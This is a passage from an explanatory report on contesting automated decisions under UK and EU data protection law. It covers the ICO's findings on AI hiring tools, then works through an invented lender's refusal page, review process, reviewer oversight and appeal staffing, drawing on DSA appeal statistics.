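| Chatbot interviews | A follow-up email about the decision, which mentioned the right to human intervention | Any procedure for handling requests |

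The employer with the behavioural games could have fixed much of this easily by adding a few lines about the decision and a link to its existing form to the rejection email. The employer with the chatbot had a harder job, because it needed to appoint and train reviewers.

The ICO thinks many employers mistakenly believed that a general privacy notice also met their separate duty to tell each candidate about the decision in their own case. Some employers included relevant information in rejection emails. But the ICO saw little evidence that employers explained how their tools reached decisions, and no evidence that they gave candidates information about accuracy.

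The regulator's findings on review are less clear. One chapter of its report says many employers had standard procedures for contesting recruitment decisions and providing human intervention. Another says such procedures were not widely in evidence, and mentions two employers that offered human review as a general way to settle disputes. The "many" may include employers with only ordinary complaints procedures, which wouldn't necessarily lead anyone to reread an application.

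When the ICO asked, employers almost always said that rejected candidates rarely queried decisions. The ICO said it couldn't tell why from its evidence. Few queries are weak evidence that candidates approved of an automated decision when employers never told them about it.

### Risk assessments with no risks in them

A *data protection impact assessment* is a document describing what an organisation plans to do with personal data and how it will deal with the risks. It should also record where the data comes from. The law requires one when the processing is likely to be high-risk, and the ICO says automated hiring decisions probably are. To fill it in properly, an employer would have to work out whether its manager or its software was rejecting people.

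The ICO found that several employers hadn't done a data protection impact assessment, though its chapter on these assessments, *DPIAs*, gives no counts. Many had left the risk section incomplete or identified no risks. Most of those with an incomplete section had signed off the assessment without recording any advice from their data protection officer. In one case, a single member of the legal team wrote, reviewed and approved the assessment.

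An employer that used a chatbot for first interviews identified risks and rated the overall remaining risk as "very high". It then took no measures to reduce that risk and didn't consult the ICO, although it should have. On the form, it had answered "unsure" to the question of whether the processing involved automated decisions under Article 22.

All 16 employers agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations, and the ICO's *Next steps* says it set them a deadline. The report announces no penalties, although the ICO believes the old law already required the safeguards it found missing.

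### Who knows what, and who can reverse a rejection

The vendor knows which of the graduate's answers its software scored and how much each one counted. Only the employer can withdraw the rejection, and it knows whether anyone read his application and whether there are still interview places. Employers often seem to know little about how the vendor's tool works, since most of the impact assessments contained only limited descriptions of it.

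Some employers made this worse by sending candidates to the vendor's privacy information instead of their own. The ICO called this poor practice, because the employer using the tool is accountable for the decision. A candidate may then write to the vendor, which can explain his score but can't invite him to an interview. If the tool also uses outside data, as the plaintiffs in the Eightfold lawsuit allege Eightfold's does, the employer may not know about that source and so can't disclose it.

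The ICO's earlier *AI in recruitment outcomes report* (2024) was based on voluntary audits of companies that make recruitment tools. According to the law firm Wiggin, the report said that contracts should make clear who gives candidates privacy information, and that vendors should give recruiters relevant technical information about the AI's logic. ITPro's *AI recruitment tools are still a privacy nightmare* adds that recruiters have to establish which company is the controller and which is the *processor*, the company that handles data on the controller's behalf.

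Those terms settle who is responsible, but the review also has to happen while places are still open. Suppose the employer rejects the graduate on 5 October and he asks for a review the next day. Interviews begin on 19 October and offers go out on the 30th. The employer has one month to respond, until 6 November, which is a week after it has filled the places. He could argue that waiting so long is an undue delay, but the places would already be filled even if he won.

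A contract that took the recruitment calendar seriously would require the vendor to:

- forward any candidate's request to a named person at the employer within one working day;
- supply the candidate's answers, score and main reasons within two or three days, with the source of any data that he didn't provide himself;
- give the employer's reviewer a way to reverse a rejection in the system, including one that the software sent automatically.

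The employer would have to keep a few interview places free until it had dealt with the requests. Recruitment agencies that run the software need similar terms. In *Algorithms in the hiring room*, James and Capper (2026) also advise employers to review their agreements with suppliers and agencies.

### What jobseekers told researchers

The ICO commissioned the research agency Revealing Reality to ask jobseekers about automated hiring. The resulting report, *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), describes four online focus groups, each about two hours long, with 33 people who had recently applied for jobs. Three groups covered entry-level, graduate and mid-level roles, and the fourth was mostly people with negative views of automation. The researchers also interviewed an in-house recruiter, an agency recruiter and the owner of a company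 that sells recruitment software.

The participants' views depended on how much the software did:

- Most were comfortable with software that filtered applications by basic requirements, and thought that employers already used it.
- They saw advantages in software that narrowed the field for a human to choose from, but worried that it would miss context or depend too much on keywords.
- Most disliked software that assessed candidates and made recommendations, although some thought that tests were fairer than keyword searches.
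- All of them reacted negatively to fully automated hiring.

The jobseekers wanted to know when and how employers used automation, what data it processed and how it reached decisions. None could recall seeing any such information while applying for jobs. Several had tried to work it out from clues, such as a very fast reply or identical rejection emails from different companies.

The research had only 33 participants, so it can't show what share of the public holds any of these views. The agency deliberately included people with strong opinions and gave extra weight to groups that biased software might disadvantage, such as older applicants and ethnic minorities. The agency also couldn't be sure that software had decided any of the participants' applications. Even so, it is significant that none of them could remember a notice, since they had been applying for jobs for months and were discussing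 this subject.

Most participants also doubted that fully automated hiring happened in practice. They may be right about job offers, since the ICO's findings concern the early stages. But a candidate rejected by software at the first stage never reaches the human at the end. The recruiters weren't always better informed. The agency recruiter thought there might be a law, possibly the GDPR, that gave candidates a right to human review.

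### The volume problem

Employers mainly object that they can't read every application. Candidates now use AI to write applications quickly, so employers receive more of them, and each may reveal less about the person. The law firm Blake Morgan's *When the computer says no* calls it almost a cliché that AI tools now score applications drafted by AI. Employers told the ICO that automation also shortened hiring, improved the quality of final-stage candidates and helped them keep staff.

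The numbers in the example support the objection. Spending five minutes on each of the 8,400 unread applications would take 700 hours, or about four months of one person's time. Even some jobseekers sympathised, including a focus group participant who thought that having a person check the software's results would be a waste of time.

The ICO says employers can either involve a human meaningfully in every decision or let the software decide and provide the safeguards, so they don't have to read everything. Since February 2026 the law has made the second option easier. If 2 per cent of the 8,400 asked for a review, and each review took half an hour, the employer would need 84 hours instead of 700. The employer would still save time unless about one in six people asked.

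This deals well with the cost, but employers have less reason than lenders to do the reviews properly. A lender that corrects a mistake gains a customer, whereas an employer with 300 good candidates for 100 places gains little from finding another. A focus group participant who applied for mid-level jobs said that when candidates are wrongly rejected for junior roles, "it doesn't really matter because you'll still have 10 people" who could do the work. It matters a good deal to the person rejected, particularly if several employers use the same vendor's tool and it misjudges them each time.

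Employers also worry that explanations will help candidates game the tests, and some trade body members doubted that the public would understand such explanations. The ICO replied that the information needn't be complex or reveal how to get a high score. It wants employers to say how they use the tool to make decisions, how accurate it is and what safeguards exist.

Another obstacle, according to participants in an ICO roundtable, is that employers won't offer safeguards while they are unsure whether their managers' involvement is meaningful. The simplest solution is to offer a review to every rejected candidate. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO's draft guidance recommends something similar when an organisation can't tell which people a decision will affect significantly.

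### Europe's regulators turn to hiring in 2027

An employer that is wrong about whether a person or software makes its hiring decisions has a bigger problem in the EU than in the UK, because the EU's prohibition on automated decisions still applies. Under the Working Party's guidelines, however, a company that receives tens of thousands of applications may be able to rely on the contract exception, because it may need automation to draw up a shortlist.

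On 11 November 2026 the EDPB announced that its coordinated enforcement in 2027 will cover automated decision-making in recruitment. Under this programme, national data protection authorities examine the same issue in their own countries. According to Privacy Track, the authorities will look at the prohibition on solely automated decisions and at candidates' right of access when employers use automated screening tools.

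Each authority decides whether to take part, and can either just gather facts or open formal investigations. The UK is outside the programme, though British companies that recruit in the EU could still receive questions. As of early December, the EDPB had not published a common method. If the authorities ask only for written policies, many employers will send a document describing a process in which a manager makes every decision. The authorities would learn much more from records of which applications the manager opened.

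## An online loan service step by step: where organisations struggle

Tidewell Loans is an invented British lender whose software decides 20,000 online applications a month and refuses 15 per cent of them. As with the loan applicant in earlier examples, a credit bureau has put another woman's unpaid phone bill in the file of Ruth Palmer, Tidewell's invented customer. Tidewell wants to tell Ruth where its data came from and let her reach someone who can reverse the refusal, but it could fail her at almost every step.

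Few small businesses run a service like this. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the likely costs and effects of the regulator's new guidance, estimates that 1 per cent of UK businesses, or about 44,000 firms, made automated decisions in 2024. Among large businesses, the share was 10 per cent. In finance, 75 per cent of firms used AI that year, and 55 per cent of their AI applications involved some automated decision-making, though only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. These figures depend on how firms describe their own systems. The ICO infers that many systems keep a human involved, but its review of hiring found employers who were wrong about whether theirs did, so the true figures may be higher.

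### The data behind the refusal

On Tuesday 2 February 2027, Ruth applies for £7,000 to replace the van she works from. She enters her income and rent. Tidewell's software fetches her file from Northgate Credit Reference, has another supplier check her phone for signs of fraud, and estimates her essential spending from her postcode and household size. It then reduces this information to 80 variables, including "defaults in the past 24 months: 1".

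Tidewell can lose track of its sources at that "1", which doesn't show that Calder Mobile, the phone company, reported the debt or that Northgate passed it on. If Tidewell buys files from two bureaus and keeps only the total, its staff won't know which bureau to name. Estimates cause a different problem, since Tidewell's own software produced the figure for Ruth's essential spending and no outside source supplied it.

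Tidewell can fix this by saving each supplier's file as it arrived and storing, next to every variable, a reference to the entries behind it. Bureaus update their files, so a reviewer who fetched Ruth's file again two weeks later might not get the data the software used. For an estimate, Tidewell should keep the inputs and the version of the formula. If nobody can trace older data any more, Tidewell can say so and list the possible suppliers.

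Missing records can make a review impossible. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that hears disputes about social media platforms' decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) records more than 10,200 decisions that year, but in 7,378 of them the platform hadn't supplied the content in dispute, so the centre found for the user by default. The centre received over 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but could review fewer than 150. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, even when the user had provided all the agreed details for locating it. In other cases they may have been unwilling to supply it. Either way, users gained little, because the centre's decisions aren't binding and nobody had examined whether the suspension was right.

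### A sample refusal page

Twenty seconds after Ruth submits her application, she sees this:

> **We can't offer you this loan**
>
> You applied for £7,000 over 36 months (application 48213). Our software made this decision on 2 February 2027. No member of staff has looked at it.
>
> **What counted most**
>
> - An unpaid phone bill of £312 lowered your score from 480 to 410. We need 450.
> - Your rent takes up 40% of your take-home pay. This had a smaller effect.
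>
> **Where we got the data**
>
> - Income of £2,450 a month and rent of £980: you gave us these on your application form on 2 February 2027.
> - Unpaid phone bill: Calder Mobile reported it to Northgate Credit Reference on 14 August 2026. Northgate sent it to us on 2 February 2027.
> - Essential spending of £640 a month: we estimated this from your postcode and household size on 2 February 2027.
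> - Fraud check on your phone: Orrin Checks ran this on 2 February 2027, and you passed.
>
> **Is something wrong?**
>
> **Ask a person to review this decision** (link)
>
> The link opens a case with a lending reviewer, who can approve the loan. You can tell us what's wrong in your own words and add documents if you want to. You can also call 0808 157 0142 or write to us. We aim to answer within five working days. If you need an answer sooner, you can tell us by when.

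Ruth can see at once that the bill isn't hers and that she was refused the loan because of it. She also knows which two companies hold the wrong record, so she can start correcting it while Tidewell reviews her case.

Some suppliers don't want to be named on such a page. A data broker's contract may require secrecy because the broker expects complaints or doesn't want rivals to know who its customers are. The contract doesn't remove Tidewell's legal duty to disclose sources, so Tidewell should get the broker's agreement to be named before buying the data, and use another supplier if the broker refuses. A private individual has a better claim to anonymity. If a former landlord had given a reference in confidence, the page could say "a reference from a previous landlord" and describe what it said, so that Ruth could dispute it.

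Fraud checks are harder to explain. Suppose Ruth had bought her phone second-hand and a previous owner had used it to apply for loans under false names. If Tidewell explained exactly what Orrin had detected, fraudsters would learn to change phones between applications. If it told Ruth only that it "couldn't verify her details", she wouldn't know what to send. Tidewell could write instead: "A check by Orrin on the phone you used raised a concern. A reviewer can clear this up if you show identification on a video call." The reviewer would see the full result, and Tidewell would record what it had withheld from Ruth and why.

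In a few cases Tidewell can't tell the applicant even that much, because money-laundering law can make it an offence to reveal that a firm has reported someone. Those cases need a specialist. Staff may start to use "fraud" as a reason for not explaining ordinary refusals, so a manager should check how often they withhold information.

### From the link to the right desk

Ruth clicks the link at 19:55 and writes, "I've never been a Calder customer." The form has to let her explain this, and some appeal forms may not. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta didn't allow Facebook and Instagram users to challenge its decisions effectively. RTÉ reported that the appeal process didn't appear to let people explain themselves or add evidence. Other companies struggle with complaints too. Auditors examining compliance with the Digital Services Act gave the most negative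 opinions on content moderation duties, and the consultancy KPMG lists complaint handling among the worst areas.

#### Checking her identity

Tidewell has to check that the person asking for a review is the person it refused. Lenders often do this with questions based on the credit file, such as "Which of these phone companies do you have a contract with?" Ruth would fail, because the expected answer is Calder. People whose files are wrong are the most likely to need a review, so the file is a bad basis for the check.

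A one-time code sent to the phone number on her application would be enough to open the case. Tidewell doesn't need a passport scan to read a complaint about a decision. It can ask for stronger proof later, before paying out money or sending her a copy of her file.

#### Chatbots and help desks

Many customers will ignore the link and type "why was I refused" into the chat window. A chatbot can explain what a credit score is, but it can't approve a loan, and it may keep offering help articles to someone who has already said the debt isn't hers. Staff at a general help desk may not be able to help either if they can see only that an application is "closed".

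Article 12 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and other intermediaries to give users a point of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. This doesn't cover an ordinary lender's website, but Tidewell could adopt a stricter rule of its own. If a customer disputes a refusal or asks for a person, the chatbot would immediately open a review case and give her the case number. Help desk staff need a button that does the same, so they don't have to judge whether she has a good argument. The ICO says organisations must apply the safeguards consistently and not at their discretion, which is hard to reconcile with letting whoever answers the phone decide whether to open a case.

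Tidewell could test this by having employees pose as refused customers each month, using chat, phone and post, and measuring how long each request takes to reach a reviewer.

#### How much evidence to ask for

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes evidence sufficient to start a review from evidence sufficient to overturn a decision. To start a review, the paper requires evidence of a serious possibility of error. Ruth's one sentence probably meets that standard, though it wouldn't be enough to get her the loan.

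Even the lower standard would be too strict for Tidewell, because UK law gives Ruth a review on request, with or without evidence. But the distinction is useful for designing the form. Tidewell should make every field optional except Ruth's message, then have the reviewer ask for whatever evidence the decision depends on. If the form required a letter from Calder, Ruth couldn't request a review until she had persuaded a company she has never dealt with to write one.

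An open form will attract some requests that don't belong there. In an extreme case, described in *Report Appeals*, Tumblr's owner Automattic received 161 appeals over earlier reports in the first half of 2025. It classed 159 as invalid and rejected the other two. Without seeing the appeals, an outsider can't tell whether users misunderstood the form or Automattic defined "valid" too narrowly. Tidewell should keep a sample of the requests it turns away and have someone outside the team read them.

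#### People who can't use the form

Some of Tidewell's applicants got help with the application from a relative or filled it in on a library computer, and they may not be able to use the appeal form alone. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy (2026)* says a usable appeal needs support for affected people, along with clear eligibility, plain language and a form that is easy to file. That support should include a phone number on the refusal page, staff who fill in the form for the caller, and a simple way to authorise someone else to act. Phone requests should be handled as the same kind of case as online ones, in the same queue. If they go to a separate inbox that someone checks once a week, the people with the fewest alternatives will wait longest.

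### What the reviewer sees and can do

On Friday 5 February a reviewer opens Ruth's case. His screen shows her message at the top, then the entries in the bureau's file as they stood on 2 February, then the variables and how much each moved her score. The Calder entry belongs to a different Ruth Palmer, who was born in 1971 and lives in Leeds. The applicant was born in 1989 and has never lived there. The reviewer excludes the entry, checks that she can afford the repayments, and approves the loan.

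He can do this only because Tidewell lets him approve loans of up to £15,000 on his own. If he needed a signature from the risk department, the case would join another queue, and he would soon learn which overrides the department disliked. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends an internal appeal unit that is structurally separate from the people who made the original decision. For Tidewell, that means keeping reviewers out of the team that built the scoring model, and out of sales, where they would have an incentive to approve too much.

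#### Do reviewers correct the software or defer to it?

AI advice can both correct people's mistakes and lead them into new ones, and the balance varies with the task. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimate across a 25 per cent threshold. This corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times, about 7 per cent of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make experts abandon right answers more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

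*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is closer to Ruth's case. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a claim, here over a debt. Reviewers, some with AI help, checked whether the creditor's paperwork met the legal requirements. AI help raised accuracy on the date of the last payment from 78 per cent to roughly 88, and on the debtor's address from 85 to about 90. But when the AI was wrong, reviewers who used it tended to do slightly worse than those without it.

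Judges, too, sometimes reject software's recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, describes a trial in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and other studies in which judges often overrode such recommendations.

These studies suggest that Tidewell should use software to find facts for the reviewer, not to recommend an outcome. For instance, it could highlight the mismatched dates of birth but not display "Refusal likely correct". Tidewell could also have the reviewer record his view of the disputed entry before he sees the score, which would show how often reviewers change their minds afterwards. This won't solve the problem, because some experts in the tissue study formed their own view first and still gave it up.

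Overriding the software doesn't always improve the decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines lending scenarios in which a human lender sees a warning that the model's prediction is uncertain, then decides. The lender may pass on the model's bias by deferring to it, or add their own by refusing someone the model would have accepted. Some decision-makers do better than the model, but nobody knows how to identify them in advance. *Man and machine* cites a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac in which age, employment and race predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice.

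Tidewell avoids one of these dangers because its reviewers see only refusals, so they can't turn an approval into a refusal. They could still give some groups the benefit of the doubt more readily than others. Tidewell should compare reversal rates between groups and between reviewers, and have two reviewers assess the same sample of cases without knowing each other's answers.

### The reply and the record

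Tidewell emails Ruth the same afternoon to tell her that the bill belongs to someone else, that the reviewer has approved her loan at the rate she first applied for, and that Tidewell has reported the mix-up to Northgate. It also warns her that other lenders will see the bill until Northgate removes it.

If the reviewer had upheld the refusal, the applicant would need a reply that dealt with what she wrote. "We have reviewed your application and our decision remains the same" would leave her unsure whether anyone had read it. A better reply would be: "We agree that the phone bill isn't yours and have ignored it. We still can't lend £7,000, because the repayments would leave you with less than £100 a month. We could lend £3,500." The reply should also tell her how to take the matter further, for example to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial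 firms in the UK.

The record needs to show what the reviewer did, because Uber couldn't prove what its own reviewers had done in its Amsterdam case. Tidewell's system can log most of this automatically, including which entry he excluded and why. Tidewell must also keep the bill from reappearing the next time Northgate sends a file.

The record also helps Tidewell find other refusals with the same fault. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) points out that existing appeal processes were designed for human decisions and errors. Software that confuses two customers may make the same mistake for everyone with a common name, so Tidewell should reopen every refusal where the dates of birth don't match, without waiting for people to ask.

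### The staffing arithmetic

Tidewell makes 20,000 decisions a month, 3,000 of which are refusals. If 4 per cent of the people refused ask for a review, Tidewell gets 120 requests a month. At 45 minutes each, these take 90 hours, which is well within what one full-time employee can do. But if the reviewer has other duties and can spend only 75 hours a month on reviews, that is enough for only 100 cases.

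A shortfall of 20 cases is harmless in the first month, but the backlog grows by 20 every month. After five months, 100 people are waiting. That is a month's work for the reviewer, so a new request waits a month and Tidewell starts to miss the UK's one-month limit. Under the two-week limit that EU law sets for reviewing platform workers' suspensions, it would have started missing the deadline after about two and a half months.

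If 20 per cent ask, there are 600 requests a month, which take 450 hours, or the work of about three full-time people. With capacity for only 100 requests a month, the service's backlog grows by 500 a month. The wait for a new request reaches one month after six days and five months by the end of the first month.

Small changes in capacity also matter. Social Media Today reported that Meta's moderation staff for the EU had fallen by 23 per cent, from about 7,700 to 5,900. The same cut at Tidewell would reduce its capacity to 77 cases a month, and the wait would grow to one month in less than two months instead of five.

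Tidewell can close the original gap without hiring anyone if it cuts the average review from 45 minutes to 37. A better screen could easily save eight minutes for a reviewer who has to open four systems to find the bureau's file. Telling reviewers to hurry would be a mistake, because time pressure seemed to make errors larger in the tissue study. Matching demand also won't clear an existing backlog. To clear 100 waiting cases in five months, Tidewell would have to handle 140 a month.

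### Is 4 per cent realistic?

The Digital Services Act makes large online platforms report how many of their decisions users appeal. Lenders don't publish comparable figures, but the platforms are a reasonable comparison because software makes most of their decisions too. In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million decisions by eight platforms and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority automatically.

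According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary user content in the EU from January to June 2025 and received 2.25 million complaints about such removals, equal to 9.5 per cent of the total removed. It closed 108.7 million accounts and received 3.8 million complaints, or 3.5 per cent. The rate for accounts is low probably because most closures were for "account integrity", a category likely to include many fake accounts whose creators didn't bother to appeal. For accounts closed over fraud and deception, complaints equalled 37 per cent of closures. These percentages are approximate, since some complaints concern decisions from earlier periods.

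Applied to Tidewell's 3,000 refusals, with capacity for 100 reviews a month, they give the following results:

| Share who ask | Requests a month | Hours of work | A new request waits a month after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (all Facebook account closures) | 105 | 79 | 20 months |
| 4% (Tidewell's assumption) | 120 | 90 | 5 months |
| 9.5% (Facebook content removals) | 285 | 214 | 16 days |
| 20% (high-demand case) | 600 | 450 | 6 days |
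| 37% (Facebook accounts closed for fraud) | 1,110 | 833 | 3 days |

A rate of 4 per cent is possible but near the bottom of the range. A lender may get fewer requests because many refused applicants will try another company, and some know that they can't afford the loan. But Tidewell's refusal page makes asking easy and tells people precisely what to dispute. Until Tidewell has a few months of its own figures, it should plan for about 10 per cent and arrange for trained underwriters to help if the number goes higher.

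#### How often appeals succeed

Facebook restored content after 35 per cent of complaints about removals, and restored accounts after 23 per cent of complaints about closures. By early 2026, users had appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a personal analysis of platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, Maynard calculated reversal rates ranging from 9.6 per cent at YouTube to 93.5 per cent at the retailer SHEIN.

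These figures may be unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the reports of the eight largest social media platforms for the same half-year and found errors or inconsistencies in all of them. Maynard also found that out-of-court bodies decided 85.5 per cent of disputes against the platform, but default decisions may account for much of that. Where Appeals Centre Europe could look at the content, it overturned 59 per cent of decisions. For suspended accounts, the figure was 35 per cent.

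Tidewell can't derive a target from reversal rates like these. A rate close to zero could mean its software is excellent or its reviewers approve whatever the software decides. A rate of 90 per cent would mean it is refusing people for a reason its own staff don't accept, in which case it should fix the software before hiring more reviewers.

#### Why Tidewell can't match Facebook's speed

Meta reports a median time of 0.9 hours for deciding complaints on Facebook and Instagram. This doesn't show that a lender's reviews could be just as fast, because they fall under a different law with different requirements. Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Verfassungsblog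 (2024) argued that this may allow staff to supervise the system at a high level without examining each complaint.

Under UK law, Ruth can have a human review her own case, so it wouldn't be enough for Tidewell to have software reprocess appeals while a manager watches the statistics. Tidewell can automate the work around the review, such as fetching files, sending reminders and drafting the reply.

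### Would more accurate software reduce the demand?

Spending the money on a model that makes fewer mistakes, as Tidewell might prefer, would prevent only some requests, because people who have been refused correctly can also want someone to look at their case.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this with 1,919 American jobseekers. Each made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision and what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent). They also randomly varied whether the system offered an explanation, whether it offered a human option from the start, whether it offered a human review after rejection, and whether it was independently audited for bias.

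People were 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it offered a human review after rejection. An explanation added 12.8 points and a bias audit 6.8. Having a human make the initial decision added about 27 points, almost as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30 per cent to 10. The value of a review changed by less than three points across the range of error rates. If people valued it only because it corrects mistakes, it should have mattered more when the system made more of them.

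The experiment has limits that matter to a lender. The choices were hypothetical, appeals took no time or effort, and no system had an error rate below 10 per cent. Choosing a system that offers a review is also different from asking for one. But given the result, it would be risky for Tidewell to cut its review team just because the model has improved.

Wang and colleagues also summarise two earlier studies of loan decisions. Lyons and others found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. Yurrita and others found that adding a human supervisor to the system didn't make people consider it fairer. So a sentence on the refusal page such as "Our experts oversee this system" would be a poor substitute for the link.

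### What it costs, and who pays for delay

The ICO's draft assessment gives Tidewell little help with its budget. The ICO estimates that reading the new guidance will cost each organisation £111. It gives no figure for handling requests or keeping records because it attributes those costs mostly to the legislation, not to its guidance.

If a reviewer's time costs £35 an hour, 90 hours a month cost £3,150, or about 16 pence for each of the 20,000 decisions. If 20 per cent of refused applicants ask for a review, the monthly cost is £15,750, or 79 pence a decision. Building the data records and the reviewer's screen would cost more at first. But even at the higher figure, reviews are a small expense for a company lending thousands of pounds at a time.

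Tidewell may still be tempted to economise on reviews, because a slow review mostly harms the applicant. The ICO's assessment says that when automated decisions go wrong, the delay, stress and unfair outcomes often fall on the individual. Ruth loses work every day that she has no van. If she can't wait, she may borrow from someone else at twice the interest, and she will still be bound by that contract if Tidewell later apologises.

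The question about urgency on the refusal page is meant for people like her. Suppose 12 of the 120 monthly requests are urgent and Tidewell promises to review those within two working days. These reviews take nine hours a month, which Tidewell can manage even with a backlog. But the reviewer then has time for only 88 of the other 108 cases, so the wait for those cases reaches a month after about four and a half months instead of five. A fast queue helps the people who need it most but makes everyone else wait longer, unless Tidewell adds staff.

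Tidewell can reduce the harm in other ways while a case is open. It can hold the interest rate at the level on the day of the application, so that a customer who wins her review doesn't pay more because it took three weeks. If the reviewer has confirmed that she can afford part of the loan, he can release that part at once. If Tidewell's software cut an existing customer's credit limit, the company could restore the old limit until the review is finished, unless there are signs of fraud. A new applicant can't ask for the whole £7,000 in advance, because Tidewell might never get it back. Her best protection is a reviewer who opens the case that week.
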